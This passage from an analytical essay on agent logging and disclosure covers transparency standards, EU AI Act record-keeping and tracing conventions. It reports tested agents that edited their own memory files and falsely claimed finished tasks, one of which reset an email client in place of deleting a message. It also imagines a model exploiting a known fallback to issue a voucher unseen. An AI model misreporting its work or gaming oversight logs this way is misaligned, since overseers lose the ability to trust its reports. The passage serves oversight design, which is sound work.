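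Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels for users, they can ask the system why it just did something and get an immediate explanation. This is useful if the explanation comes from a record of which routine ran, but a product could offer the feature and still mislead people if a language model makes up the explanation afterwards.

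Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the period of use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other provisions require companies to keep logs for at least six months in most cases.

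These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the obligations the European Commission proposed to delay. The final law is now in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it moved the date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products as August 2, 2028. The bicycle shop's agent would probably never fall under Article 12, since answering customers' email is not in itself a high-risk use.

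OpenTelemetry, an existing open-source standard for tracing what programs do, could hold most of the record. In 2025, its draft conventions for AI agents provided separate entries for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. They also had separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded, which would expose a silent substitution. The conventions made recording the full input optional.

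The conventions had no standard source field, but an investigator could sometimes work out the source from IDs. A model's request for a tool and the log entry for the tool's execution can carry the same ID. If a tool ran with no matching request, the scaffold probably started it. This inference fails when the software doesn't record IDs consistently, so it would be simpler for developers to add a source field themselves.

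The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorization and security. Identity standards could help show which agent sent a message, and authorization standards could show what it had permission to do. Neither would show whether the model or a fallback wrote the message unless the standards also covered the source of each action.

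### Objections to disclosure and logging

The best-supported common objection is that an agent may write the log people use to judge it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own memory files, and in several cases they reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A researcher asked one agent to delete an email about a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email client instead and announced that the account reset was complete, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

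Developers should have separate software write the log where the agent can't edit it, and compare the log with outside records such as the mail server's. Developers also have an interest in what the log says, since attributing an action to a "fallback routine" may be less embarrassing than attributing it to the "model". An evaluator can check for mislabeled actions by deliberately triggering each default. If they feed the shop's scaffold 50 unreadable replies, the log should name the stock apology 50 times. Even if all 50 entries are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, so evaluators should run more than 50 trials for an important default.

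Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in their index that signed its web requests. A signature lets a website confirm which product sent a request, but it doesn't show which part of the product initiated it.

Privacy is a serious objection to logging the exact input to the shop's model, because that input contains customers' emails. Regulators face the same problem with cars. Under the draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car's display should show when someone turned automated driving on or off, but data protection rules limit access to the exact times.

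Developers can keep the trigger, source and model version in the main log, since these contain little personal data. They can put the full input in a separate encrypted file that investigators open only after an incident and that the company deletes after a set period. After the file is deleted, nobody can replay the event, but the main log still shows which part of the system acted.

Companies may also object that prompts and fallback rules are trade secrets. Regulation 157 offers a workable answer by letting manufacturers keep confidential safety analysis on their own premises, provided they open it to inspectors and preserve it for ten years after production of the vehicle ends. The objection is also weaker for some companies, since seven of the 30 agents in the index have open-source frameworks, though the companies with the most valuable software may be the ones that don't publish it.

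The risk of abuse is a better reason for secrecy. A customer who knew about the stock apology could send the shop strange messages to try to confuse the model and collect $20. The developer could give the list to evaluators in confidence, but should also fix the rule, because customers may find it by accident.

A note in Regulation 157 equates 2,500 log entries with six months of driving, or about 14 a day. An agent's log needs far more storage because it includes the model's inputs. If the shop's agent calls the model 100 times a day with 20,000 tokens each time, the inputs total about 8 megabytes a day, or 3 gigabytes a year. At typical cloud prices of a few cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about a dollar a year. A company with a million such agents would pay about a million dollars a year, though successive inputs repeat much of the same text, so compression would reduce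 this considerably. Engineers' time probably costs more than storage, especially in an old scaffold where many parts of the code can send an email.

Users may ignore what developers disclose, and few shop owners are likely to read a table of defaults. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of coding agents in a biology laboratory, warn that complex traces can overwhelm people and that reliable agents make them complacent. They recommend showing each user what is relevant to the task and giving organizations a right to the full records after an incident. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a specialized setting.

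In an experiment, a live display of the R5 robot's routines nearly doubled viewers' scores for understanding the robot, which is evidence that a short explanation at the right moment helps. The shop's software could put a note beside the email in the owner's outbox saying "Sent automatically because the assistant's reply could not be read." Such a note might also make people too ready to blame software for the next odd email, so it should appear only when the source field names a default. Developers should test these labels before relying on them, because the R5 experiment tested a robot's display, not inbox labels.

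The last objection is that disclosure could spoil a test if the model learns about the defaults. A model that knew about the stock apology could write something unreadable to send a voucher without leaving a voucher command in its output. Changes to the prompt did alter behavior in the shutdown experiments with Gemini, but those changes were instructions, not descriptions of defaults. The evidence that models exploit published defaults in this way is therefore indirect at best.

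Evaluators can receive the list of defaults before the test, keep it out of the model's input and publish it afterwards. If they suspect that the model saw the list in training, they can change what a fallback does and check whether unreadable replies become more or less common. Human participants may judge an agent differently once they know its defaults, so researchers can show the list to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups.
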